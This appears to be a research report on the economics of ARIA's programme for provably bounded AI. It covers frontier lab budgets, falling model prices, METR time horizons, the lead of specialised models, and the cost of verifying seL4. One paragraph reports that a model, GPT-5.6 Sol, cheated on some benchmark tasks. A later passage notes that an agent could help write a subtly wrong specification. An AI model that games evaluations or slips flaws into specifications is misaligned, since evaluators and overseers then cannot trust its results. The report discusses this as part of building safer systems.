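ARIA's yearly budget for the programme would have paid for about ten hours of OpenAI's research and development in 2025, and the programme's entire budget would have paid for a day and a half. The yearly budget would have covered at most 22 hours of Anthropic's research computing in the first half of 2026.

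The gap has also grown very quickly. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's 2023 computing bill at $433 million, only about 19 times ARIA's later yearly budget. ARIA's total is fixed, so the ratio rises whenever a laboratory spends more.

The laboratories' plans suggest that frontier spending will keep rising. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 to expect a computing bill of around $600 billion, and by July the figure was $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

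### Why a small programme can still achieve something

The gatekeeper design starts from models that somebody else has trained, so ARIA does not have to build its own frontier model. If it did, these ratios would be decisive, since the cancelled award came to about $12 million a year and OpenAI paid Microsoft almost 900 times as much for research in 2025. ARIA was counting on frontier spending as an input to its research. In its June 2025 call, Dalrymple's programme asked applicants how they would use increasingly automated AI research to speed up their own. It also asked them to predict how their results would improve, allowing for general progress in AI.

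A verification team that uses a frontier model through an API pays only for its own use, while the laboratory's investors and other customers cover most of the cost of training. Competition between laboratories also helps the team. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. But the team depends on companies that could raise prices or restrict access. If it wants to train its own controller, it may also have to bid against them for computing, and according to Anthropic's filing, computing is significantly more expensive when bought short-term than under long contracts.

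Proof tools are easy to share. &Truth is building on Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and on existing open-source libraries. Kim reports that &Truth also plans to open-source its own foundational libraries. If it does, a university group working on a verified controller could use them for free.

The frontier labs have begun to pay for proof research themselves. Anthropic, for example, worked with the company Theorem to verify security properties of open-source libraries. A lab can outspend ARIA on proof research with a tiny fraction of its budget, since 0.1% of Anthropic's current computing bill would be $39 million a year.

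However, better proof-writing AI mainly improves the verifier, and guaranteed-safe AI also needs a world model and a specification. A proof that a software library handles memory safely does not describe how a hospital's patients respond to a drug. Someone still has to pay for a model of each domain, and the laboratories have less reason to do so because their general-purpose products work without one. A small programme would probably get the most from its money by concentrating on those models and specifications.

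### Customers, sales and upkeep

Frontier laboratories also have customers who pay for further research. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion. Revenue has therefore covered most of its spending so far. A verified controller earns nothing until somebody installs it, so its developers depend on grants until then.

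OpenAI relies much more on investors. It spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, then raised $122 billion in a single round (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) suggests it will need much of that money soon. Its spending could fall sharply if investors lost confidence, but even if OpenAI cut its 2025 research budget by 90%, it would still spend about 86 times as much as ARIA.

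OpenAI also spent $5.7 billion on sales and marketing in 2025, about 256 times ARIA's yearly budget. A verification team can use an existing frontier model or proof library, but it needs its own sales force. Selling matters to the sceptical claim that nobody would use verified AI even if it worked, because a hospital or grid operator has to hear about a product and trust its supplier before buying it.

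Software also needs upkeep after the research ends. Under ARIA's 2025 timetable, the teams building its modelling tools would finish in August or September 2027 and hand the code to the new machine-learning organisation. That organisation's award has been cancelled, so another organisation has to maintain the code. Anthropic, by contrast, has signed computing contracts that last up to 20 years.

A small share of frontier companies' money would substantially increase funding for guaranteed-safe AI. Anthropic's third-quarter costs included $2 billion in charges for a scheme that matches employees' donations to charity. One percent of that sum, or $20 million, would nearly equal ARIA's budget for a year, though the recipients would then have to find people to hire.

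### The shortage of people

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann estimated in December 2025 that only a few hundred people in the world know how to write the kind of proof that large verified systems need. Companies that verify ordinary software recruit from the same group. Suppose &Truth spent half of its $70 million on specialists who cost $500,000 a year each. It could employ 35 of them for two years, perhaps a tenth of the world's supply. Hiring on that scale could slow work on bounding AI in the short run. Over time, well-paid jobs might persuade more students to learn the subject.

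Machine-learning researchers are more numerous, but frontier laboratories pay far more than a public programme can. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. The UK government's AI Security Institute has advertised technical posts at up to £145,000, and postdoctoral researchers at British universities typically earn £40,000 to £50,000. At OpenAI's average, the £18 million for the organisation that ARIA wanted to create would have paid eight people for two years, with nothing left for computing. At the AI Security Institute's top salary, it would have paid about 60 people for two years, before pensions and taxes.

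The conditions of the award made hiring harder. The organisation had to be in the UK, so foreign recruits had to be willing to move. It had to be a non-profit, so it could not offer the shares that make up much of the pay at frontier companies. It also needed very strong cybersecurity, and its funding from ARIA would last only two years.

ARIA evidently doubted that a strong team would come on those terms. It made the ability to attract world-class machine-learning talent both an eligibility requirement and a selection criterion. Applicants had to explain how they would recruit top scientists and engineers, and a chief executive if they had none. ARIA suggested that they attach letters from people who would join if the bid succeeded. It also invited leading AI companies to set up a British non-profit for the purpose, which would have let the programme draw on a frontier laboratory's staff.

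People don't choose jobs on pay alone, and ARIA made intrinsic motivation one of its selection criteria. Sequent's technical head, Ramana Kumar, is a former Google DeepMind safety researcher who earlier helped create a compiler with a proof of correctness. But few people have experience with both frontier AI and large proofs. The 2026 cybersecurity call from Dalrymple's programme is for teams that combine security engineering, formal methods and AI, and ARIA runs a matching service for applicants who need collaborators with skills they lack.

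## How fast is general-purpose AI improving and getting cheaper?

A verification team that spends a year recruiting will start out competing with better and cheaper general-purpose models than it planned for. The lowest price for a fixed level of capability has been falling by a factor of about 13 each year. The price of the best model available at any time has not fallen in the same way, and the cost of a finished task has sometimes risen because newer models do more computing before they answer.

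Meta's models illustrate all of this. The figures below come from *Meta*, a page on the company by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as of late November 2026. The score combines results from a range of tests, and the setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model and setting | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder, max | 44 | $6.95 |
| Muse Wonder, high | 41 | $4.56 |
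| Muse Spark 1.3, max | 37 | $2.39 |
| Muse Ember, max | 36 | $0.14 |
| Muse Ember, xhigh | 34 | $0.12 |

Muse Spark 1.3 was new at the start of September. Less than three months later, Muse Ember scored within a point of it at about one-seventeenth of the cost. But Muse Wonder, Meta's best model, cost nearly three times as much per task as Muse Spark 1.3. Raising Muse Wonder's reasoning setting from "high" to "max" adds three points to its score and 52% to its cost.

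### The price of a fixed level of capability

The 13-fold figure comes from *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), which found that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, the cost falls to about 8%, or one-thirteenth, of its starting level in a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) explains the method, which was to find the cheapest way, at successive dates, to reach a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of AI is falling four times faster than the price of DNA sequencing did and 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries.

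Their main example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for $0.0004 a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the decline at roughly 725-fold. That is about 80-fold a year, six times the average rate, so a typical buyer should expect a slower decline.

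The rate of decline varies widely by task. In an earlier study, Epoch AI, the research group that published Roodman's report, found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The fastest declines were the most recent, and Epoch AI was unsure they would last. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on another.

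Other methods give much slower declines. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers with benchmark scores to estimate how token prices changed at constant quality. (Companies charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word.) The quality-adjusted price roughly halved each year, falling by 0.73 log points. When Zhu instead tracked each model's own price, as statistical agencies do for software, the decline was only about 10% a year. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices took 1.1 years to halve for economy models and 1.55 years for mid-range ones.

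Much of the disagreement arises because the two methods track different prices. Roodman follows the cheapest model that reaches a given score, so his figure applies to a buyer who switches whenever a cheaper option appears. Zhu's index covers prices across the whole market, including models that few cost-conscious buyers would choose. Zhu's result is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Excluding those whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models but moved the annual rate by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the main estimate.

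Roodman's figure is usually more relevant to a verified system. If a verified controller's performance stays fixed after launch, its customers can compare it each year with the cheapest general model that performs as well, and they have no reason to care about the average.

### The price of the best model and of a finished task

Gundlach and colleagues warn that much of the progress on benchmarks has depended on more expensive models, so the scores are a misleading measure of what buyers get for their money. A company that always moves to the best model may pay more even as the price of last year's capability falls sharply.

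Such increases can occur even when token prices stay the same. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis estimated that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 cost about $0.26 per task. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that Meta charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. In September, Artificial Analysis reported that Muse Spark 1.3 on its "xhigh" setting cost $0.55 per task at the same token prices, about double the July figure. Some of the increase may reflect a difference in settings, and the newer model was better, but a customer who budgeted from token prices alone would have badly underestimated the cost.

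Zhu found the same effect across the market. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use rose faster than token prices fell. This is compatible with Roodman's 13-fold decline, because Roodman holds the score fixed and lets the buyer switch to a smaller model. Many buyers instead use newer models to get better work.

A verified system's competitor therefore depends on the task. If the task has a clear standard and exceeding it adds no value, the competitor is a small model whose price is falling fast. If every improvement in quality is worth money, the competitor is the best model available, which may stay expensive but keeps improving.

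### Downloadable Chinese models

Competition from Chinese models that anyone can download also helps push prices down. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), any company with suitable computers can run the model and sell access to it, so no host can charge much more than its running costs. The investment firm a16z gives this as one reason for falling prices, citing Meta's earlier downloadable models and those of the French company Mistral.

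In the summer of 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash that cost $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens. Willison (2026) thought it might be the best value of any model at the time. Muse Spark cost about nine times as much for input and 16 times as much for output.

The Republican chairs of two US House committees reported in November 2026 that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting downloadable Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good at the work. The chairs called this a security risk and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A ban would remove some of the cheapest competition from markets such as power grids, where verified AI has its best prospects. It would also stop verification teams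 from using the models as components there. Losing that option would matter because a downloaded model stays the same until its user changes it, so a proof about it stays relevant.

Chinese models are not always the cheapest by cost per task. In September, Artificial Analysis gave the Chinese model GLM-5.3 a score of 60 at $0.68 per task, and Muse Spark 1.3 a score of 61 at $0.55. (The firm has since changed its scale, so these scores are not comparable with those in the table.) Tabarrok argues that downloadable models threaten the frontier companies less than they seem to, because those companies are also cutting the cost of any given level of performance. Which side wins makes little difference to a verified competitor, because both are driving prices down.

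### The cost of training

Falling prices for users partly reflect more efficient training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly developers learn to reach the same capability with less computing. They placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using scores from 38 benchmarks, and assumed that

C = k log F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is the amount of computation used to train it, and b measures the quality of the training method. The constant k, the gain in capability from extra computing, came from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family share a training method and differ mainly in scale. Its average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of

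exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

each year. The uncertainty is very large. The three families gave central estimates of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range ran from 1, meaning no progress at all, to 50.

A small verification programme benefits from this trend if it can learn the methods. At a sixfold annual improvement, a training run that costs $12 million today would cost $2 million in a year and about $330,000 in two. This gives the programme another reason to start with world models and specifications, which do not lose value as a training run does. However, frontier companies keep many of their best methods secret, so outsiders may not get the full sixfold gain.

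### How long a task can models finish?

The best-known measure of what AI models can do comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs, and the model is usually several times faster.

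METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve of the form

log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b log t,

where p is the probability of success, t is the human time, and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the results. The 50% horizon is the value of t that makes the right-hand side zero. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

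Horizons have grown faster than Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, expected. In January 2026, when the longest was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, she forecast that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours within weeks of that forecast. METR published its latest results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

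The individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier set took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The new set has longer tasks, but for most of them, the time a person would need is an estimate that nobody has checked by doing the task.

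Cheating also makes a model's horizon hard to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules on some tasks, and its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. A model that cheats on a test might also break a rule at work, which is one reason someone might want a proven limit on its behaviour.

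*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate is therefore safer to use in a forecast than the horizons themselves. However, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means a constant doubling time does not show that models are improving at a constant rate.

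METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a program can usually check. The November update added tasks that require judgement, such as designing an evaluation that METR could use in its own research. Faisal reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations good enough to use, although Claude Opus 5.5 came close. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Faisal puts the internal figures at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Employees often give a model work that depends on unwritten knowledge of a project, which helps explain the gap.

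The difference between tidy and untidy work puts provably bounded AI at a disadvantage. When Epoch AI studied whether progress had sped up, it found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and developers can therefore train models on automatic feedback. Answers to tasks with a world model and a formal specification are also easy to check by computer, so the tasks best suited to verification are likely to be among those where general-purpose models can improve fastest.

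### What happens to a specialised rival's lead

Suppose a team has a design for a specialised system that would be A times better than today's general models at some task. The system takes D years to build, and general models improve by a factor g each year. By launch, the general models are g^D times better than they were at the start, so the specialised system's remaining advantage is

A/g^D.

With A = 10, g = 3 and D = 2, this is 10/9, or about 1.1, so a tenfold lead almost disappears before the first sale. ARIA likewise planned two years of funding for a new organisation to build specialised models, but cancelled the award in response to trends like these.

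The result depends heavily on g. The table below starts from the same tenfold advantage and uses the growth rates measured above.

| What the advantage is measured in | g | Advantage left after two years | Time until none is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-adjusted token price, from Zhu | 2.1 | 2.3 | 3.2 years |
| The example above | 3 | 1.1 | 2.1 years |
| Computation needed for training, from Ho and colleagues | 6 | 0.28 | 1.3 years |
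| Length of software task, from Faisal | 10 | 0.10 | 1 year |
| Cheapest way to reach a fixed score, from Roodman | 13 | 0.06 | 11 months |

A and g must measure the same thing. If a controller wastes a tenth as much electricity as a general model, a drop in the price of the general model's tokens does not reduce that advantage. A developer therefore needs to know how fast general models are improving at the particular job, and for most jobs nobody has measured this.

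The developer needs time after launch to recover its costs, so the system must launch with a lead over general-purpose AI. To stay ahead for L years after launch, it needs an advantage of more than g^(D + L) when development starts. With g = 3, a two-year build and three years of sales, that is 3^5, or 243. At the same g, a team that started with a tenfold advantage and finished in six months would launch with a 5.8-fold advantage and lose it about 19 months later. Any time spent on proofs adds to D and so raises the starting advantage required.

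### Specialised models that lost their lead, and one that kept it

In March 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a model trained on general text and about 363 billion tokens of financial documents, many from the company's own archives. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier. Later that year, Li and colleagues compared the two models on a test of arithmetic questions about company reports. GPT-4 answered about 76% correctly and BloombergGPT about 43%. Bloomberg's unusual data did not make up for the difference in general ability.

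Something similar happened in medicine. In May 2023, Google reported that Med-PaLM 2, a model it had adapted for medicine, scored 86.5% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Six months later, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reached 90.2% with GPT-4, using carefully designed prompts and no additional medical training. Both cases involve answering written questions, which general-purpose language models do best, so they are weaker evidence about machinery.

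Chess programs have kept their lead much longer. In August 2025, OpenAI's o3 won a chess tournament for general-purpose models organised by Kaggle, a Google-owned competition site. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, guessed that it played at a rating of about 1,200. Stockfish, a free chess program, is rated above 3,600 on the lists for chess engines. A 400-point difference corresponds to tenfold odds, so if the two scales were comparable, the 2,400-point gap would mean odds of about a million to one. At g = 3, an advantage that large would last more than 12 years. The exact rules of chess let a small program examine millions of positions a second, which a large language model cannot do cheaply.

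A grid controller is somewhat like Stockfish, since it works with known physics and has to act quickly. A hospital system that reads patients' notes is more like Med-PaLM 2. However, a general-purpose agent that can run other software could use a specialised grid controller, just as it could use Stockfish. The specialised system would then still have a market as a tool.

### When the formula misleads

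The formula assumes that general models already offer some of what the buyer wants. A grid operator who insists on a guarantee gains nothing from an unverified model, even one that has improved tenfold. For that operator, a provably bounded system competes with current practice instead. If current practice improves by 5% a year, a tenfold advantage over it is still about ninefold after two years.

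Price may also matter very little. If an AI system made a decision for Britain's grid every five minutes, and each decision cost as much as one of Artificial Analysis's tasks does with Muse Wonder on its highest setting, the total would be about $730,000 a year. In the illustration at the start of the report, an unconstrained controller saved £300 million a year. A 1% difference in those savings would be worth about five times the entire AI bill, so even free AI would hardly change the operator's choice.

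Improvement also has limits, since a controller cannot save more than the grid wastes. Once a general model is close to the best possible performance, it cannot keep improving by a factor of three. The specialised system's advantage then shrinks towards 1 and stays there, instead of falling far below 1 as it would under the formula. The two systems would perform about equally well, and the buyer could choose the one with a proof.

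The specialised system may also improve during development. If it improves by a factor of s a year, its advantage at launch is A(s/g)^D. With s = 2 and the other numbers unchanged, a tenfold lead falls to 4.4-fold. If the team builds on a frontier model and can quickly switch to each new version, s is close to g and the system keeps most of its lead. This is a reason to prefer proof methods that do not depend on the details of a particular model.

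The proof for Damare and colleagues' microgrid design does not depend on the neural network, so an engineer could replace the network with a better general-purpose model and keep the proof, as long as the new model responded quickly enough. Whoever owned the model of the grid, the specification and the backup would then have the lasting advantage, while the specialised neural network would lose its lead at the rate the formula predicts.

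## Why did ARIA stop funding its own specialised models?

In autumn 2025, ARIA cancelled the £18 million award for a new organisation to build specialised models. Dalrymple had concluded that general-purpose models would soon have most of the abilities the organisation was supposed to develop. ARIA moved the money into proof tools, and in 2026 it also dropped its plan to demonstrate verified AI on power grids and other physical systems. Nobody had yet built a specialised model to compare with the general-purpose ones.

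### What the £18 million would have bought

The winner of ARIA's June 2025 call would have adapted frontier models to write world models, estimate probabilities within them, search for proofs, and train controllers in a form that is easy to verify. The call described a secure facility that would contain the frontier models and release only narrow applications with mathematical guarantees.

ARIA paid a few teams to spend three and a half months preparing bids, and opened the competition to everyone else. It knew that general-purpose models might catch up, so it required bidders to measure how well off-the-shelf tools already did each job. ARIA could then judge how much a dedicated team was adding.

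Dalrymple explained the cancellation in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements of the last four or five showed the same thing. He came to think he would probably select none of the bidders, because he expected many of the abilities to arrive "soon by default". He mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, who suggested stopping immediately. Dalrymple agreed, and the chief executive approved the decision.

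The decision came close to the 1 October deadline for bids, which ARIA planned to review in late October. So it probably reflected Dalrymple's view of the technology more than the quality of the bids, although he already knew the teams that ARIA had paid to prepare them.

### Why the physical applications went too

ARIA had planned to choose two to four application areas in July 2026 and to have deployable products or real pilots in them by the end of 2027. In 2026, it cancelled the second round of awards for this work. The first-round projects could finish, and ARIA considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress.

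ARIA said it stopped because rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". (Dual-use AI can do serious harm as well as good.) The original plan made most sense if developers withheld such AI from the public, because customers would have needed something like ARIA's secure facility to benefit from it. If anyone can call a powerful model through an API, a verified product has to compete with that model directly.

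Developers sometimes hold back their most capable models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. But in June it launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*). Two months of restricted access would not have helped a programme that needed until the end of 2027 to deliver its first products.

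### Proof tools for fleets of AI agents

Nora Ammann, previously the programme's technical specialist, took over as director in 2026, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann observes that AI agents now write software much faster than anyone can verify it. She proposes an open-source toolkit that would let many agents produce proofs in parallel.

Ammann argues that existing proof software was designed for people and would not handle proofs that are orders of magnitude larger. In her design, each agent works on its own copy of a shared database of models, specifications and proofs. The database can reject a new theorem unless it comes with a proof that passes the checker, so agents can build on each other's results without trusting each other.

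The toolkit would also handle certificates for systems that contain neural networks. The barrier function in the microgrid example is one kind of certificate. If a system is too complicated for an engineer to find such a function by hand, an AI could learn one through training. The checker would only have to confirm that the function meets the required conditions, which takes much less work than finding it.

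Frontier companies would use this toolkit. Dalrymple expects them to want to train models on its problems, because a proof checker is harder to fool than a set of tests. Models trained this way would make the toolkit more useful.

Ammann acknowledges some of the plan's weak points. How much work people can hand to AI agents depends on how reliable those agents are, and she asks whether it is safe to assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. An agent could help write a subtly wrong specification, even though a sound checker would reject a false proof. In *Collaboration infrastructure for safeguarding AI*, the research lab Ink & Switch, which is building part of the toolkit, calls failure to achieve all of the programme's goals "the likely outcome", though it still expects to produce useful open-source components.

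Ammann also changed how the programme tries to make the world safer. Dalrymple had hoped to persuade rival developers to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. Ammann instead aims for societal resilience, making software and infrastructure harder to attack whether or not the rivals agree. In Dalrymple's game, this resilience would give developers less reason to choose the safe design, because it lowers the chance that mainstream AI causes a catastrophe. In the main case, each player gains by abandoning that design once players put the chance of catastrophe below 34%.

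### Cybersecurity first

Software is an easier place to start than a power grid because its behaviour depends on much less of the outside world. An attacker who works only over a network has to find an input that makes the code do something its designers did not intend. In the cybersecurity call of May 2026, ARIA argues that no such input exists if the code is proven to follow its specification. The argument does not cover phishing, misconfigured systems or physical attacks. ARIA attributes 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks to attacks that proof could prevent.

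In one of ARIA's example projects, a team would verify the software that decides which devices may connect to which over WireGuard, a system for encrypted connections between computers. The team would prove that only authorised devices can learn about a protected machine or reach it, and that this remains true whenever someone adds a device, changes a key or withdraws access. The team would assume that the encryption works and that the identities supplied to the software are genuine.

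The call offers £20 million in total. Three to six teams would receive about £2.5–3.5 million each to build verified components, and a separate team would receive £2–3 million to attack them. In each eight-week cycle, the builders have six weeks to produce and verify a component. The attackers then have a week to break it, and the builders spend the last week studying the results and choosing a harder target.

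ARIA expects each team to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. About seven cycles fit between September 2026 and November 2027, so a team could spend up to £1.4 million on computing, or roughly half of a typical award. The cancelled organisation would have developed its own AI for finding proofs, whereas these teams can spend the money on the best AI available.

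No results are public yet. The first round closed on 1 July 2026, and ARIA planned to start the projects on 1 September. The second round closed on 31 October, with decisions due on 30 November, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026). On 3 December, ARIA's funding page still listed no winners. ARIA promised an announcement about the first round "in the coming months" and gave no dates for the next one.

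### What the pharmaceutical project delivered

The startup HASH led a first-round applications project on drug companies' supply chains. It held more than 100 interviews with over 80 supply-chain professionals at more than 40 companies. HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* describes six possible uses of verified AI, from planning factory capacity years ahead to rescuing shipments that are getting too warm.

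The shipment example shows what a specification could look like outside software. If a delayed vaccine shipment is approaching its temperature limit, a controller could send it by another route, pause it in cold storage or replace it with stock from elsewhere. The controller tries to minimise waste, delay and cost, but some actions are forbidden. For example, it must never deliver a batch that has failed or still needs a quality assessment, or divert stock from a higher-priority destination to a lower-priority one.

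HASH models such systems with Petri nets, which represent a process as tokens that move between places. A token might be a batch of vaccine, and the places might be a lorry, a warehouse and quarantine. In HASH's version, each token also carries quantities that change continuously and partly at random, such as temperature exposure and remaining shelf life. A verifier could try to prove that the probability of a forbidden state, such as a spoiled batch reaching a clinic, stays below a chosen limit. HASH's chief executive, Dei Vilkinsons, describes the method in a post on Ink & Switch's programme notebook. Petrinaut, an open-source library for building these models, now runs inside HASH's platform.

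The interviews are some evidence that assurance would be worth paying for. Staff often repeated an AI system's analysis by hand, even when the system rarely made mistakes, because they could not trace its reasoning. The AI therefore added work instead of saving it. HASH sells software to this market and has an interest in the finding. The complaint was also partly about the lack of explanations, and a proof that a controller stays within its limits does not explain why it recommended a particular supplier.

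Most companies were far from ready for a verified controller. Getting usable data was the most consistent obstacle. Many decisions also depended on knowledge that experienced staff had never written down, and outside suppliers were sometimes unable or unwilling to share information. HASH suggests that companies first combine their data and document their decisions, and automate actions last. Many interviewees did not want full automation in the near term, although some companies were working towards highly autonomous supply chains.

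HASH planned pilots with multinational firms for 2026. In May, Vilkinsons wrote that the company was working with industry to develop, test and deploy systems ready for verified AI. HASH has not reported a controller running with a proof.

### The three sceptical claims again

ARIA is still testing the claim that nobody can formally specify real-world safety. HASH's work is partial evidence against that claim, because a rule about failed batches is easy to state precisely. But HASH also wants to avoid "disproportionate harm" to some regions or groups of patients, and such harm is much harder to define. ARIA's original test also required a tool that experts without mathematical training could use to write the models. HASH instead built its models with the University of Oxford and other researchers funded by ARIA.

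The programme no longer includes a test of the claim that a provably safe system would not be economically competitive to train. The cancelled organisation would have trained a controller with proven limits and compared it with uncertified ones. Better frontier models may make the proof easy to find, but the controller could still perform poorly because it must stay within those limits.

Nobody has tested the claim that the economy would adopt mainstream AI even if verified systems worked. ARIA judges its cybersecurity teams partly on whether anyone is likely to use what they build. But a verified WireGuard component competes with other network software, so its success would not prove that a hospital or grid operator would choose a provably bounded controller over a general-purpose agent. HASH's pilots would be a more direct test of the claim if any of them reached automated action.

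### Did specialised AI lose the race?

In February 2024, *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture* called the plan "the most credible alternative to scaled transformers", the type of model behind today's frontier AI. Less than two years later, ARIA was building tools for those same models to use, which suggests that specialised bounded AI had lost. The award would have paid for two years of work, and general-purpose AI has been improving fast enough that a specialised model could lose even a tenfold lead in that time.

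Yet Dalrymple planned to adapt frontier models rather than build a rival from scratch, and the award would have paid for the adaptation. Vilkinsons writes that people in the programme originally thought this fine-tuning was necessary for using the mathematical toolkit, but no longer do. If an ordinary frontier model can write a world model and search for proofs, paying a separate organisation to teach it would waste money. Frontier companies have their own reasons to improve their models' mathematics and programming, so ARIA was probably right to stop duplicating their work on these tasks.

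The case is weaker for the controllers. A frontier company has little reason to train a controller for the British grid in a form that is easy to verify, or to compare it with an unverified one. World models are a mixed case because general-purpose AI can help write them but may not be the best tool for learning them from data. Ammann's thesis puts less emphasis on machine learning designed for that purpose, but HASH continues to invest in this work because it thinks the question still matters.

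ARIA has not lowered the value it wants from applications. Dalrymple looked for an application whose full deployment would be worth billions of pounds in total, and Ammann looks for applications worth hundreds of millions a year. At the 5.33% discount rate in Dalrymple's game, £100 million a year for ever is worth about £1.9 billion, so the two targets are similar. But the demonstration on a physical system has slipped. Ammann intends to move towards energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, and may open another applications call in 2027. Even if the call opened in January, the teams would have less than a year before the programme ends.

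## What did it cost to verify software by hand, and who uses the result?

Verified software was available long before ARIA turned to it. The two best-documented examples are seL4, the core of an operating system, and CompCert, a compiler. Researchers wrote the proofs for both by hand, and proving seL4 correct took about nine times as much work as writing it. Both perform nearly as well as ordinary software on the usual speed tests. Even so, most of their known users work in fields such as defence, aviation and vehicle control, where a failure can cost far more than a proof.

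### What the seL4 team proved

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a bug in it can damage anything else on the machine. A microkernel contains only the essentials and leaves jobs such as controlling a network card to ordinary programs. NICTA, an Australian research centre, wrote the seL4 microkernel in about 8,700 lines of C and finished the main proof in July 2009.

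*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a proof that connects three layers: an abstract specification of what each kernel operation must do, a more detailed design of how to do it, and the C code that implements the design. The team proved that the design allows everything the C code can do, and that the specification allows everything the design can do. The C code therefore never departs from the specification and, in particular, never crashes.

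Later security proofs show that a program running on a correctly configured seL4 cannot read or change data without permission. The team also proved that the compiled kernel matches the C code, so the proofs no longer assume that the compiler is correct.

The trusted base still includes the hardware, the start-up code, some hand-written assembly and the management of the processor's caches. The confidentiality proof does not cover what a program could learn by timing the caches. Researchers were still working on a proof about timing in 2026, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026).

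Early use of the kernel, including in student projects, had revealed 16 defects in its C code. Verification found another 144. Many were simple typing errors, but plenty could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

### What the proof cost

Klein and colleagues recorded the effort in person-years:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
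| Writing the specification and formal design | 0.5 |
| Proving that the design meets the specification | 8 |
| Proving that the C code matches the design | 3 |
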